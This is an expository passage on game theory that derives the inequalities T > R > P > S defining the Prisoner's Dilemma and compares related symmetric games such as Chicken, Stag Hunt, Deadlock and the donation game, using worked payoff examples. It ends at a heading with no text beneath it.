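# Symmetric two-by-two games in which dominant strategies leave both players worse off

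## The game, its four payoffs and the idea of dominance

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The smallest games of interest are two-by-two games, which have two players with two strategies each and so four possible outcomes. In some of these games, each player does better with one strategy no matter what the other player does, but both would be better off if both chose the other strategy. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers have used since the 1950s to think about why cooperation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, reports that a Google Scholar search for the name that year returned 62,000 results.

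The players in these games choose once, at the same time, and cannot bind themselves in advance. The games belong to non-cooperative game theory, which covers both players who cannot communicate and players who can communicate but cannot sign a binding contract (Bonanno, 2015, *Game Theory*).

### The prisoners' story

*Dominant strategy equilibrium and the prisoners' dilemma*, part of CORE Econ's open economics textbook, gives one of the many versions of the story. The police are holding two prisoners, Thelma and Louise. Each can accuse the other of a crime they may have committed together, or deny that the other was involved. If both deny, each serves one year for a less serious offence. If only one accuses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If both accuse, each serves five years.

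Suppose Thelma and Louise each care only about their own sentence. If Louise denies, Thelma gets no time for accusing and one year for denying. If Louise accuses, Thelma gets five years for accusing and ten for denying. Accusing is better for Thelma in both cases, so she does not have to guess what Louise will do. Louise can reason the same way, so both accuse and each serves five years. If both had denied, each would have served only one.

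The crime and the police matter only because they determine the prison sentences, so game theorists give the two actions general labels. Denying is called "cooperate" (C) and accusing is called "defect" (D). "Cooperate" refers to cooperation with the other prisoner, but as CORE Econ points out, it does not mean that the players have reached any agreement.

### The payoff matrix

A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. Years in prison are therefore written as negative numbers. A matrix shows the payoffs for all four outcomes. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

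| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row plays D** | T, S | P, P |

The letters are short for temptation (T, for defecting alone), reward (R, for cooperating together), punishment (P, for defecting together) and sucker's payoff (S, for cooperating alone). These traditional names suit the Prisoner's Dilemma, where T > R > P > S, but the letters themselves only mark places in the matrix. Any four numbers can go in those places, and most choices give some other game. The running example from here on has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

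| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on the two strategies and not on whether the player is Row or Column. Either player, for example, gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Four numbers are therefore enough to specify the payoffs, while a two-by-two game without symmetry needs eight. The players can still receive different payoffs in the same outcome. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

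### How much the numbers mean

Ordinal payoffs rank the outcomes and carry no other information. If the numbers 5, 3, 1, 0 are ordinal, they could be replaced by 4, 3, 2, 1 or by 100, 7, 6, −20, because each list puts the outcomes in the same order. The first list therefore does not show that mutual cooperation is three times as good as mutual defection. Bonanno points out that saying Alice's utility from Mexican food is 10 is meaningless by itself, and that adding a utility of 5 for Japanese food conveys only that she prefers Mexican food.

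Cardinal payoffs also represent a player's preferences among gambles, so differences and averages of payoffs have a meaning. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Suppose a player can either have R for certain or toss a fair coin between T and P. In the running example, the coin toss is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average, the same as R, so the player is indifferent. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gives a game in which T = 10, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −10. The ranking is the same, but the coin toss is now worth 4.5 on average and R is worth 1, so the player prefers to toss. Someone who knew only the ranking could not tell these two players apart.

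Whether a game counts as symmetric can depend on whether its payoffs are ordinal or cardinal. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early experiment with such a game, and Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reproduces their matrix. In the order T, R, P, S, one player's payoffs were 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and the other's were 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Both players rank the four positions alike, so the game is symmetric if the payoffs are treated as ordinal and written as 4, 3, 2, 1 for each player. It is not symmetric with cardinal payoffs, because the first player gains as much from P to R as from R to T, while the second gains twice as much from R to T as from P to R. Changing the zero or unit of either player's scale cannot remove that difference.

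The rest of this section needs only ordinal payoffs. Each definition below depends only on which of two payoffs to the same player is larger, so none requires comparing one player's payoff with the other's.

### Strict and weak dominance

A strategy is strictly dominant if it gives its player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other player does. In the running example, comparing Row's payoffs within each column of the matrix shows that D is strictly dominant for Row. If Column cooperates, D gives Row 5 and C gives 3. If Column defects, D gives Row 1 and C gives 0. By symmetry, D is strictly dominant for Column too.

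Now raise S from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Against a cooperator D still pays 5 rather than 3, but against a defector both strategies pay 1. D is no longer strictly dominant. It is still weakly dominant, which means that it never pays less than the alternative and sometimes pays more. (A strictly dominant strategy also fits that description, so textbooks usually keep the word "weakly" for cases where the strict condition fails.)

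Ties like this one occur in practice. In the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". In Bonanno's example, Sarah and Steven play for 100,000 dollars. If both split, they get 50,000 each. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, nobody gets anything. For a contestant who cares only about her own winnings, stealing is weakly dominant because it doubles her money if the other contestant splits, and if the other steals, she gets nothing whichever ball she picks.

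That conclusion depends on what Sarah wants, and Bonanno complains that even game theorists sometimes take selfishness for granted. Suppose Sarah would rather share the prize than take all of it and, if she gets nothing, would rather Steven won the money than nobody did. Then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does, so it is strictly dominant. The rules and the prize are the same, but her payoffs have changed, which makes it a different game. A matrix of money or prison sentences defines a game only once it is clear how the players rank the outcomes.

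### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy whose payoff is at least as high as that of any other, given what the other player does. In the running example, D is the best response to C, since 5 is greater than 3, and to D, since 1 is greater than 0. A strictly dominant strategy is the only best response to each strategy the other player might choose.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that are best responses to each other. Neither player can then gain by switching alone. Going through the four cells of the matrix:

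- From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium.
- When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can move from 0 to 1 by defecting as well. That rules out both of the mixed cells.
- From mutual defection, a player who switches falls from 1 to 0. Neither has any reason to move, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

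The result holds for any game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy. In every cell except the one where both play their dominant strategies, at least one player is using the inferior strategy and would gain by switching.

Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, notes that a pair of dominant strategies always forms a Nash equilibrium, but that there may be other equilibria if the dominance is only weak. In the version of the running example with S = 1, it is also an equilibrium for Row to cooperate while Column defects. Row gets 1 and would still get 1 after switching, while Column gets 5 and would drop to 3. The mirror image of this outcome is an equilibrium too, as is mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore wrong to state that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium when such ties occur.

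### Comparing outcomes for both players

Equilibrium concerns what a player can gain by changing strategy alone. Judging whether the players could have done better as a pair requires comparing whole outcomes, usually by a criterion named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-better than another if it is better for at least one player and worse for neither. A stronger condition is that it is better for both.

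In the running example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, so mutual cooperation is better for both. Most other pairs of outcomes can't be ranked this way. Moving from mutual defection to the outcome where Row alone defects raises Row's payoff from 1 to 5 but lowers Column's from 1 to 0, so neither outcome is Pareto-better. The same is true of mutual cooperation and the outcome where Row alone defects, because Row prefers 5 to 3 and Column prefers 3 to 0. An outcome can be Pareto-better without being better for both only if one player gets the same payoff in the two outcomes being compared. For example, if S = 1, the outcome where Row alone defects gives Row 5 and Column 1. It is Pareto-better than mutual defection because Row gains and Column loses nothing, but it is not better for both.

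An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome of the game is Pareto-better. In the running example, every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto efficient. Apt calls it a peculiarity of the Prisoner's Dilemma that its Nash equilibrium is the only outcome that is not Pareto efficient.

### Where the game came from

Flood and Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with US Air Force funding, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle into a Nash equilibrium. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician who spent that spring at Stanford, added the story of the prisoners. Harold Kuhn recounts in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, that Stanford was short of offices and put Tucker in the psychology department, where a psychologist asked what he was doing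 and then asked him for a seminar on it. In Tucker's handout, a lone confessor receives a reward of one unit and the partner is fined two; if both confess, each is fined one, and if neither does, both go free. In May 1950 Princeton accepted John Nash's dissertation, whose second example (the game above with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10) has the same structure, though Nash drew no special attention to it. Writers have usually credited Tucker with the name as well. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014), in *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?*, corrected this by going back to the handout, which is titled "A Two-Person Dilemma" and never uses the familiar name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may have been misled by a 1983 reprint of the handout that added "The Prisoner's Dilemma" to the title. The earliest known use in print is in *Games and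 Decisions* (1957), by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. They described the prisoners' story as already popular under that name, so somebody had been using it before 1957, and that may still have been Tucker.

Raiffa had met the game independently, as a graduate student at the University of Michigan. In a conversation published as *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), he recalled working through the qualitatively different games with two players and two strategies, and being struck by one in which "two wise players do worse than two dumb players". He attributed the anomaly to the structure of the game, which in a symmetric game consists of four payoffs. Dominance depends on comparing payoffs within a column of the matrix, 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, because Row chooses only the row. Whether dominant play leaves both players worse off depends on comparing payoffs along the diagonal, 3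 with 1, and neither player can move along the diagonal alone. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 produce both effects, as do Nash's and Tucker's, which raises the question of which payoff matrices do so in general.

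## The three inequalities that make the dilemma

In any symmetric two-by-two game with payoffs T, R, P and S, a player facing a cooperator gets T from D and R from C, while a player facing a defector gets P from D and S from C. D is therefore strictly dominant if and only if T > R and P > S.

Dominance alone leaves open how R compares with P. Each player gets R from mutual cooperation and P from mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is better for both exactly when R > P. Since R is already below T and P is already above S, this third inequality joins the other two into a single chain:

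T > R > P > S

This ordering defines the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conversely, any four numbers in this order satisfy all three inequalities. With strict preferences, then, the dilemmatic games are exactly the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The definition of a dilemmatic game includes only three of the six comparisons among the four payoffs, but the other three (T > P, R > S and T > S) follow from the chain, so the ranking is complete. Each player likes defecting alone best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone. A game can't be a dilemma of this kind if the players' favourite outcome is mutual cooperation or their least favourite is mutual defection.

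A ranking of the outcomes is enough to check the chain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap rather than none. For Bill, T is having both caps, R is having only the red one, P is having only the blue one and S is having none. He ranks them in that order, and Rose does the same with the colours reversed. Each therefore keeps their own cap, although both would rather have swapped.

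The labels C and D have to match the payoffs. A quiz in Runestone Academy's *What Makes a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, part of an open textbook, includes a game in which each player gets 5 if both choose the first strategy and 10 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who picked the first strategy gets 15 and the other gets −1. Labeling the first strategy C gives S > P > R > T, the reverse of the required chain. But the first strategy is dominant, so it should be labeled D. Then T = 15, R = 10, P = 5 and S = −1, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

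### Why no other outcome can be better for both

The definition requires that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A looser definition, requiring only that some outcome be better for both than mutual defection, would cover the same games.

Apart from mutual cooperation, the only alternatives are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates. The lone cooperator gets S, and dominance has already required S to be less than P. That player would be worse off than under mutual defection, however large T is. In the running example, going from mutual defection to one of these outcomes takes the cooperator from 1 to 0, and it would still do so if T were 5,000. Asking only for a Pareto-better outcome makes no difference either, because one player still loses. If D is strictly dominant, mutual defection is therefore Pareto inefficient exactly when R >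 P. (This concerns the four outcomes themselves. Players who can take turns may also care about the average of T and S, which needs cardinal payoffs.)

### Dropping one inequality at a time

None of the three inequalities follows from the other two. In the running example, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Swapping two neighbouring numbers reverses one inequality and leaves the other two true.

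If P and S trade places, P > S fails and the game is Chicken, with T > R > S > P:

| Chicken | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the usual story, two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is C and driving on is D, and if both drive on they crash. Driving on is better against a driver who swerves (5 rather than 3), but swerving is better against one who drives on (1 rather than 0). Neither strategy is dominant, so although mutual defection is still worse for both players than mutual cooperation, dominance no longer leads them to defect. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. The payoffs can differ by much more without changing the ranking. Runestone Academy's version has T = 10, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −100.

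Swapping T and R instead breaks T > R and gives the Stag Hunt, with R > T > P > S:

| Stag Hunt | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects help should go for the stag, since 5 is more than 3. A hunter who expects none should go for the rabbit, since 1 is more than 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. The hunters may end up in the worse one because they don't trust each other, but defection is not a dominant strategy.

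Swapping R and P breaks R > P and gives Deadlock, with T > P > R > S:

| Deadlock | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

D is strictly dominant, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection now gives each player 3 and mutual cooperation only 1. Two cafés deciding whether to open on Sundays would be in this position if each most wanted to be the only one open, and each earned more with both open than with both shut. Dominance leads both to open, which leaves them better off than if both had stayed shut.

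Deadlock is the easiest of the three to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the two games have the same equilibrium structure. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) points out that the number and type of equilibria in a two-by-two game depend only on the pairs of payoffs that a player compares when choosing a strategy. In a symmetric game, those pairs are T with R and P with S. A player choosing a strategy never compares R with P, because moving between them requires both players to change strategy. In *Classification by decomposition*, Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021) criticize a well-known scheme by Peter Borm on these grounds. The scheme sorts all two-by-two games into 15 classes by the players' best responses, so it does not distinguish games in which self-interest works against the common interest from games in which it serves the common interest.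 The same limitation applies to the classification in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, where Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) arrived at Borm's 15 classes by a different route.

Swaps can also describe reforms. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper on shared resources such as pastures and fisheries, gives the example of rules with enforceable penalties. A large enough penalty for defecting puts T below R and turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Cooperation is then stable once it exists, but the players still need some assurance that it will. Swapping the two lowest payoffs as well, so that S is above P, makes cooperation dominant. Chicken needs only the first of these swaps to reach the same point, and Bruns suggests that it may be easier to solve for that reason. (Bruns counts Chicken and the Stag Hunt as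 social dilemmas too, on a wider definition than the one used here.)

### Twelve symmetric games, one of them a dilemma

Four different payoffs can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Swapping the labels C and D leaves the game unchanged but exchanges T with S and R with P, so T > R > P > S and S > P > R > T describe the same game. No order stays the same under this swap, because it always reverses the ranking of T and S. The 24 orders therefore form 12 pairs, each describing one game. These 12 are the symmetric games among the 78 strict two-by-two games that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified in 1966.

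The table below lists each of the twelve games by one order from its pair. This is the order in which D is the dominant strategy or, if the game has no dominant strategy, the order in which R > P. The names come from Bruns.

| Inequality that fails | Games |
|---|---|
| None | T > R > P > S (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| R > P | T > P > R > S (Deadlock); T > P > S > R (Compromise); P > T > R > S (Peace); P > T > S > R (Harmony); P > S > T > R (Concord) |
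| T > R | R > T > P > S (Stag Hunt); R > P > T > S (Assurance); R > P > S > T (Coordination) |
| P > S | T > R > S > P (Chicken); T > S > R > P (Battle); S > T > R > P (Hero) |

With these labels, each of the other eleven games fails exactly one inequality. Six of the twelve games have a dominant strategy, D. Mutual D gives both players their highest payoff in Peace, Harmony and Concord, their second highest in Deadlock and Compromise, and their second lowest only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

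Other authors often write the friendlier games with C as the dominant strategy. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), for instance, gives Harmony as R > S > T > P, which is the order in the table with the labels exchanged. *How individuals learn to take turns* also starts from twelve symmetric games but leaves out those it classes as strategically trivial, including the Stag Hunt. Of the four that remain, only the Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant strategy.

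Suppose a computer draws T, R, P and S independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the 24 possible orders is equally likely. Two orders are dilemmas, one with D dominant and one with C dominant, so a random symmetric game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with probability 2/24, or 1 in 12. Equivalently, one strategy is dominant in half of all cases, and in one sixth of those both players would do better if they both played the other strategy.

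Huertas-Rosero, in *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games*, reached the same share by geometry. Subtracting the average from all four payoffs and then rescaling them leaves two independent numbers, so each game becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. Games with a tie between two given payoffs lie on a circle around the sphere. The six possible ties give six circles, which cut the surface into 24 equal triangles, one for each order of the payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma occupies two triangles, or one twelfth of the surface, and Deadlock occupies another twelfth. (Huertas-Rosero also divides the games into twelve kinds, but these are not the twelve in the table, and Böörs and colleagues proved that one of them is empty.)

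None of this measures how often people face such dilemmas, because payoffs in actual situations are not independent draws, and a legal system or a market may make some orders much more common than others. Even for random numbers, the result depends on ruling out ties. If someone rolls a die for each of the four payoffs, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 equally likely results. Of these, 15 satisfy T > R > P > S, one for each set of four different numbers, and another 15 satisfy the reversed chain. The total is 30 in 1,296, or about 2.3 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for continuous payoffs.

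### Ties between payoffs

A tie between R and P removes the dilemma, since mutual cooperation would then be no better than mutual defection. Either of the other two inequalities can become a tie without removing the problem entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a game a weak Prisoner's Dilemma if it satisfies T ≥ R > P > S or T > R > P ≥ S. With either tie alone, D is weakly dominant.

T = R and P = S cannot both hold in a dilemma. With T = R = 3 and P = S = 1, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, regardless of their own choice. So neither strategy is even weakly dominant, and all four outcomes are Nash equilibria.

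The Encyclopedia is wrong to call mutual defection the only equilibrium of such games, as the running example with S raised to 1 showed. The Encyclopedia also says that mutual defection is no longer a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which a player who switches alone ends up worse off. That is true if P = S but false if T = R.

Suppose that T = R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

- At mutual cooperation, each player gets 3 and would still get 3 after switching. Neither can gain, so this is an equilibrium.
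- If only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. Neither mixed outcome is an equilibrium.
- At mutual defection, a player who switches falls from 1 to 0. This is an equilibrium, and it is strict.

The game has two equilibria, and one of them is the outcome that both players prefer.

If P = S instead, the equilibria are mutual defection and the two mixed outcomes, as in the earlier example. Mutual defection is not strict, because a player who switches alone gets the same payoff.

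| | Equilibria | Is mutual defection strict? |
|---|---|---|
| T > R > P > S | mutual defection | yes |
| T = R > P > S | mutual defection, mutual cooperation | yes |
| T > R > P = S | mutual defection, both mixed outcomes | no |

The error about uniqueness matters because the Encyclopedia then suggests that rational players might be expected to reach mutual defection if it is the unique equilibrium. In a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with a tie, uniqueness cannot support that prediction. The remaining argument is that D can do better than C and can never do worse, but its force depends on what a player expects. If T = R, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has no reason to defect. If P = S, neither does a player who is certain that the other will defect. Apt considers it clear that a rational player will not choose a strictly dominated strategy, but calls the question more subtle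 for weakly dominated strategies and leaves it open.

Weak dilemmas are not rare when payoffs come in whole units. In the dice example, each of the two kinds of tie needs three different numbers, and there are 20 ways to choose three different numbers from a die. With both kinds of tie and both ways of labelling the strategies, 80 of the 1,296 possible results are weak dilemmas, compared with 30 that are strict Prisoner's Dilemmas.

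### Games without symmetry

If the game is not symmetric, Row and Column each have their own T, R, P and S, and the derivation applies to each player separately. D is strictly dominant for a player whose T exceeds R and whose P exceeds S. Mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection if each player's own R exceeds their own P. Each player's own payoffs must therefore satisfy T > R > P > S. GameTheory.net's dictionary entry *Prisoners' Dilemma* states this general form with eight different letters, c > a > d > b for one player and x > w > z > y for the other.

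Each inequality compares payoffs for only one player. The inequalities would still hold if all of Rose's payoffs were multiplied by a thousand, and it doesn't matter whether she cares more about caps than Bill does. Row's payoffs could be in dollars and Column's in years of freedom. Flood and Dresher's game, whose payoffs are not symmetric if they are cardinal, qualifies as a dilemma because 1 > 0.5 > 0 > −1 for one player and 2 > 1 > 0.5 > −1 for the other. The argument that no other outcome is better for both players also holds when payoffs are asymmetric, since a lone cooperator still gets less than that player's own P.

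Prisoner's Dilemmas are rarer when the two players' payoffs are drawn separately than in symmetric games, because each player's payoffs must satisfy the chain of inequalities. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Either of Row's strategies could be dominant, and so could either of Column's, which gives four possible pairs. For each pair, exactly one ranking per player satisfies the chain. Four of the 576 games are therefore Prisoner's Dilemmas, or 1 in 144 if all eight payoffs are independent continuous draws. Symmetry makes the dilemma twelve times as likely because any ranking that holds for one player automatically holds for the other.

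Marris and colleagues describe how the 576 games reduce to Rapoport and Guyer's 78. Treating games as the same if they differ only in the names of the strategies divides the total by four, leaving 144. Of these, 12 are symmetric, and the other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in which player is Row. Counting each pair as one game gives 66 + 12 = 78. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the 78, but a game drawn at random from the 576 has a 1 in 144 chance of being one, because each of the 66 asymmetric games covers twice as many of the 576 as a symmetric game does.

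Rapoport and Guyer put the Prisoner's Dilemma in a category of its own, "strongly stable with deficient equilibrium". *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) explains the conditions for this category. The game's only equilibrium gives neither player their highest payoff, another outcome is better for both, and neither player can get the other to change strategy by switching first or by threatening to switch.

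This last condition excludes some games in which rational players still do worse than they could. Suppose that Row has the payoffs of the running example, while Column prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone, as in the Stag Hunt:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

D is dominant for Row but not for Column, whose best response to C is C. But if Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, Column will expect Row to defect and will defect too. Both then get 1, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge Prisoner's Dilemma. It is not strongly stable in Rapoport and Guyer's sense, because if the players could respond to each other's moves and Row cooperated first, Column would get 5 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting.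 This outcome also depends on what Column knows about Row, whereas in a full Prisoner's Dilemma each player needs to know only their own payoffs.

If Column has the payoffs of Chicken instead, Row still defects, but Column's best response to D is to cooperate, since for Column S is greater than P. With the numbers from the Chicken matrix, Row gets 5 and Column gets 1. No other outcome could be better for both, because Row already gets the highest payoff in the game.

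## Why dominance can hurt both players: effects on oneself and on the other

When a player switches from C to D, both players' payoffs change. The table shows the changes in the running example, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | Change for the player who switches to D | Change for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **The other player cooperates** | T − R = 2 | S − R = −3 |
| **The other player defects** | P − S = 1 | P − T = −4 |

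D is strictly dominant because both numbers in the middle column are positive. Researchers often call the payoff difference T − R "greed" and the payoff difference P − S "fear." The last column doesn't affect dominance, because a player who cares only about their own payoff has the same reason to defect whether doing so lowers the other player's payoff by 3 or 300.

However, each player's payoff also depends on the other's choice. If both defect in this game, each gains from their own defection but loses more from the other's.

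### Adding up the two effects

The players can get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation one switch at a time. Suppose Row switches first. Row's payoff falls from P to S, and then rises from S to R when Column switches too. If Column switches first, Row's payoff rises from P to T and then falls from T to R. Both routes start at P and end at R, so

R − P = (R − S) − (P − S) = (T − P) − (T − R)

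In the running example, the first route gives 3 − 1 and the second gives 4 − 2, both equal to 2. The first term is what Row gains from Column's cooperation, and the second is what Row loses by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore better for both players exactly when each gains more from the other's cooperation than they lose by cooperating. This does not require cardinal payoffs, because R − S is greater than P − S whenever R ranks above P.

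Parfit (2001) describes the same arithmetic in cases that the philosopher David Gauthier discusses. Each person promises to give up something to provide a greater benefit to others. If everyone keeps their promises, everyone gains, because the benefits they receive outweigh what they give up. But each person would often do better still by breaking their own promise.

The benefit and the cost have to come from the same route. With T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the first route gives a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and the second gives a benefit of 9 and a cost of 7. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the smaller benefit, 3, is less than the larger cost, 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes Gauthier's interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma to the stronger property that players gain at least as much from others' cooperation as they lose from their own. Whether a game has that property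 also depends on how R and P compare with the midpoint, (T + S)/2.

### Turning Deadlock into a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Deadlock game with T = 3, R = 1, P = 2 and S = 0, defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 whatever the other does. The other's cooperation raises it by only 1, so both players do better under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation.

Now suppose that each player's cooperation becomes more valuable to the other. Add 2 to both payoffs a player can get when the other cooperates, T and R:

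| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting still gains a player 2 in either column, because T and R have risen by the same amount. But the other player's cooperation now adds 3 to a player's payoff, which is more than the 2 gained by defecting. The game is therefore now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would.

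The change also works in reverse. Subtracting larger and larger amounts from T and R in the running example produces a series of games:

| Subtracted from T and R | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | Compromise |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | Harmony |
| 6 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | Concord |

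In every row, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The rows cover five of the six symmetric games with a dominant strategy. The sixth is Peace, where P > T > R > S. Peace requires P − S to be greater than T − R, but here P − S is 1 and T − R is 2, and subtracting the same amount from T and R changes neither difference.

A more general result covers all games with finitely many players and strategies. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposition of Games*, call a game nonstrategic if each player's payoff depends only on what the others do. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show that adding such a game to another never changes the equilibria, but can change whether they are efficient. For any game, they construct a nonstrategic addition that makes the equilibria in which nobody randomises exactly the Pareto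 efficient outcomes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this means subtracting enough from T and R, as in the table. *Interplay of Elementary Interactions Causing Social Traps in Evolutionary Games* (2020) shows how external effects can instead make an equilibrium worse, for a family of games in which a player's own choice and the other's choice contribute separately to the payoff. If one strategy is best for a player whatever the other does, some set of external effects makes the equilibrium in which both choose it worse than every other outcome in which the players choose alike.

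### The donation game

In the running example, the cost of cooperating and the benefit it gives depend on what the other player does. The donation game makes both constant. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b > c > 0, and defecting does neither. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two men, John and Bill, whose blood each contains a factor that the other lacks. Giving blood costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient. Row's payoffs are:

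| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | b − c | −c |
| **Row plays D** | b | 0 |

So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. T is greater than R and P is greater than S because c is positive, and R is greater than P because b is greater than c. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. It also satisfies

T + S = R + P

since both sides equal b − c. Game theorists call this condition equal gains from switching. Rearranged, it becomes T − R = P − S, which means that defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other does.

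Every dilemmatic game with this property is a donation game plus a constant. To show this, define c as T − R and b as T − P. Then:

- T = P + b, by the definition of b.
- R = T − c = P + b − c, by the definition of c.
- S = P − c, because equal gains from switching makes P − S equal to T − R.

Subtracting P from all four payoffs leaves b, b − c, 0 and −c, the payoffs of the donation game. The condition T > R makes c positive, and R > P makes b greater than c. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) describes the donation game as a commonly used instance of a Prisoner's Dilemma with equal gains from switching. Every such Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game with a constant added to all four payoffs. The constant does not affect anyone's choice. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, for example, adds a constant to avoid negative payoffs.

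Two of the earliest Prisoner's Dilemmas are donation games in this sense. Tucker's payoffs were 1, 0, −1 and −2, which gives c = 1 and b = 2. Nash's were 10, 1, −1 and −10, which gives c = 9 and b = 11. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* tells the prisoners' story in terms of the two effects. Both prisoners face one year, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the other's. Thelma and Louise's sentences can't be described so simply, because the effects of accusing depend on what the other player does. If Louise denies, Thelma's accusation takes one year off her own sentence and adds nine to Louise's, but if Louise accuses, it takes off five and adds five.

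*On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only symmetric two-by-two game that can represent a donation game with strong altruism, which requires a cost to the altruist. That is true if the benefit b exceeds the cost c, but if b is positive and less than c, the same matrix is Deadlock. For instance, the Deadlock game above has c = 2 and b = 1, with a constant of 2 added to every payoff. Adding 2 to T and R raised b to 3 and left c unchanged.

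### Exchanging caps

The example of Bill and Rose's caps fits the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia supposes that each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, where k is greater than 1. Then T = V + kV, R = kV, P = V and S = 0, so T + S and R + P both equal V + kV. Giving away a cap lowers the giver's payoff by V and raises the other player's by kV, so this is a donation game with V added to every payoff.

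This calculation assumes that two caps are worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose V is 1 and kV is 2, but having both caps is worth only 2.5 because a player can wear only one at a time. Keeping one's cap then gains 0.5 if the other player gives and 1 if the other keeps. The gains from switching are no longer equal, but the exchange is still a Prisoner's Dilemma because 2.5 > 2 > 1 > 0.

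### What constant effects make simpler

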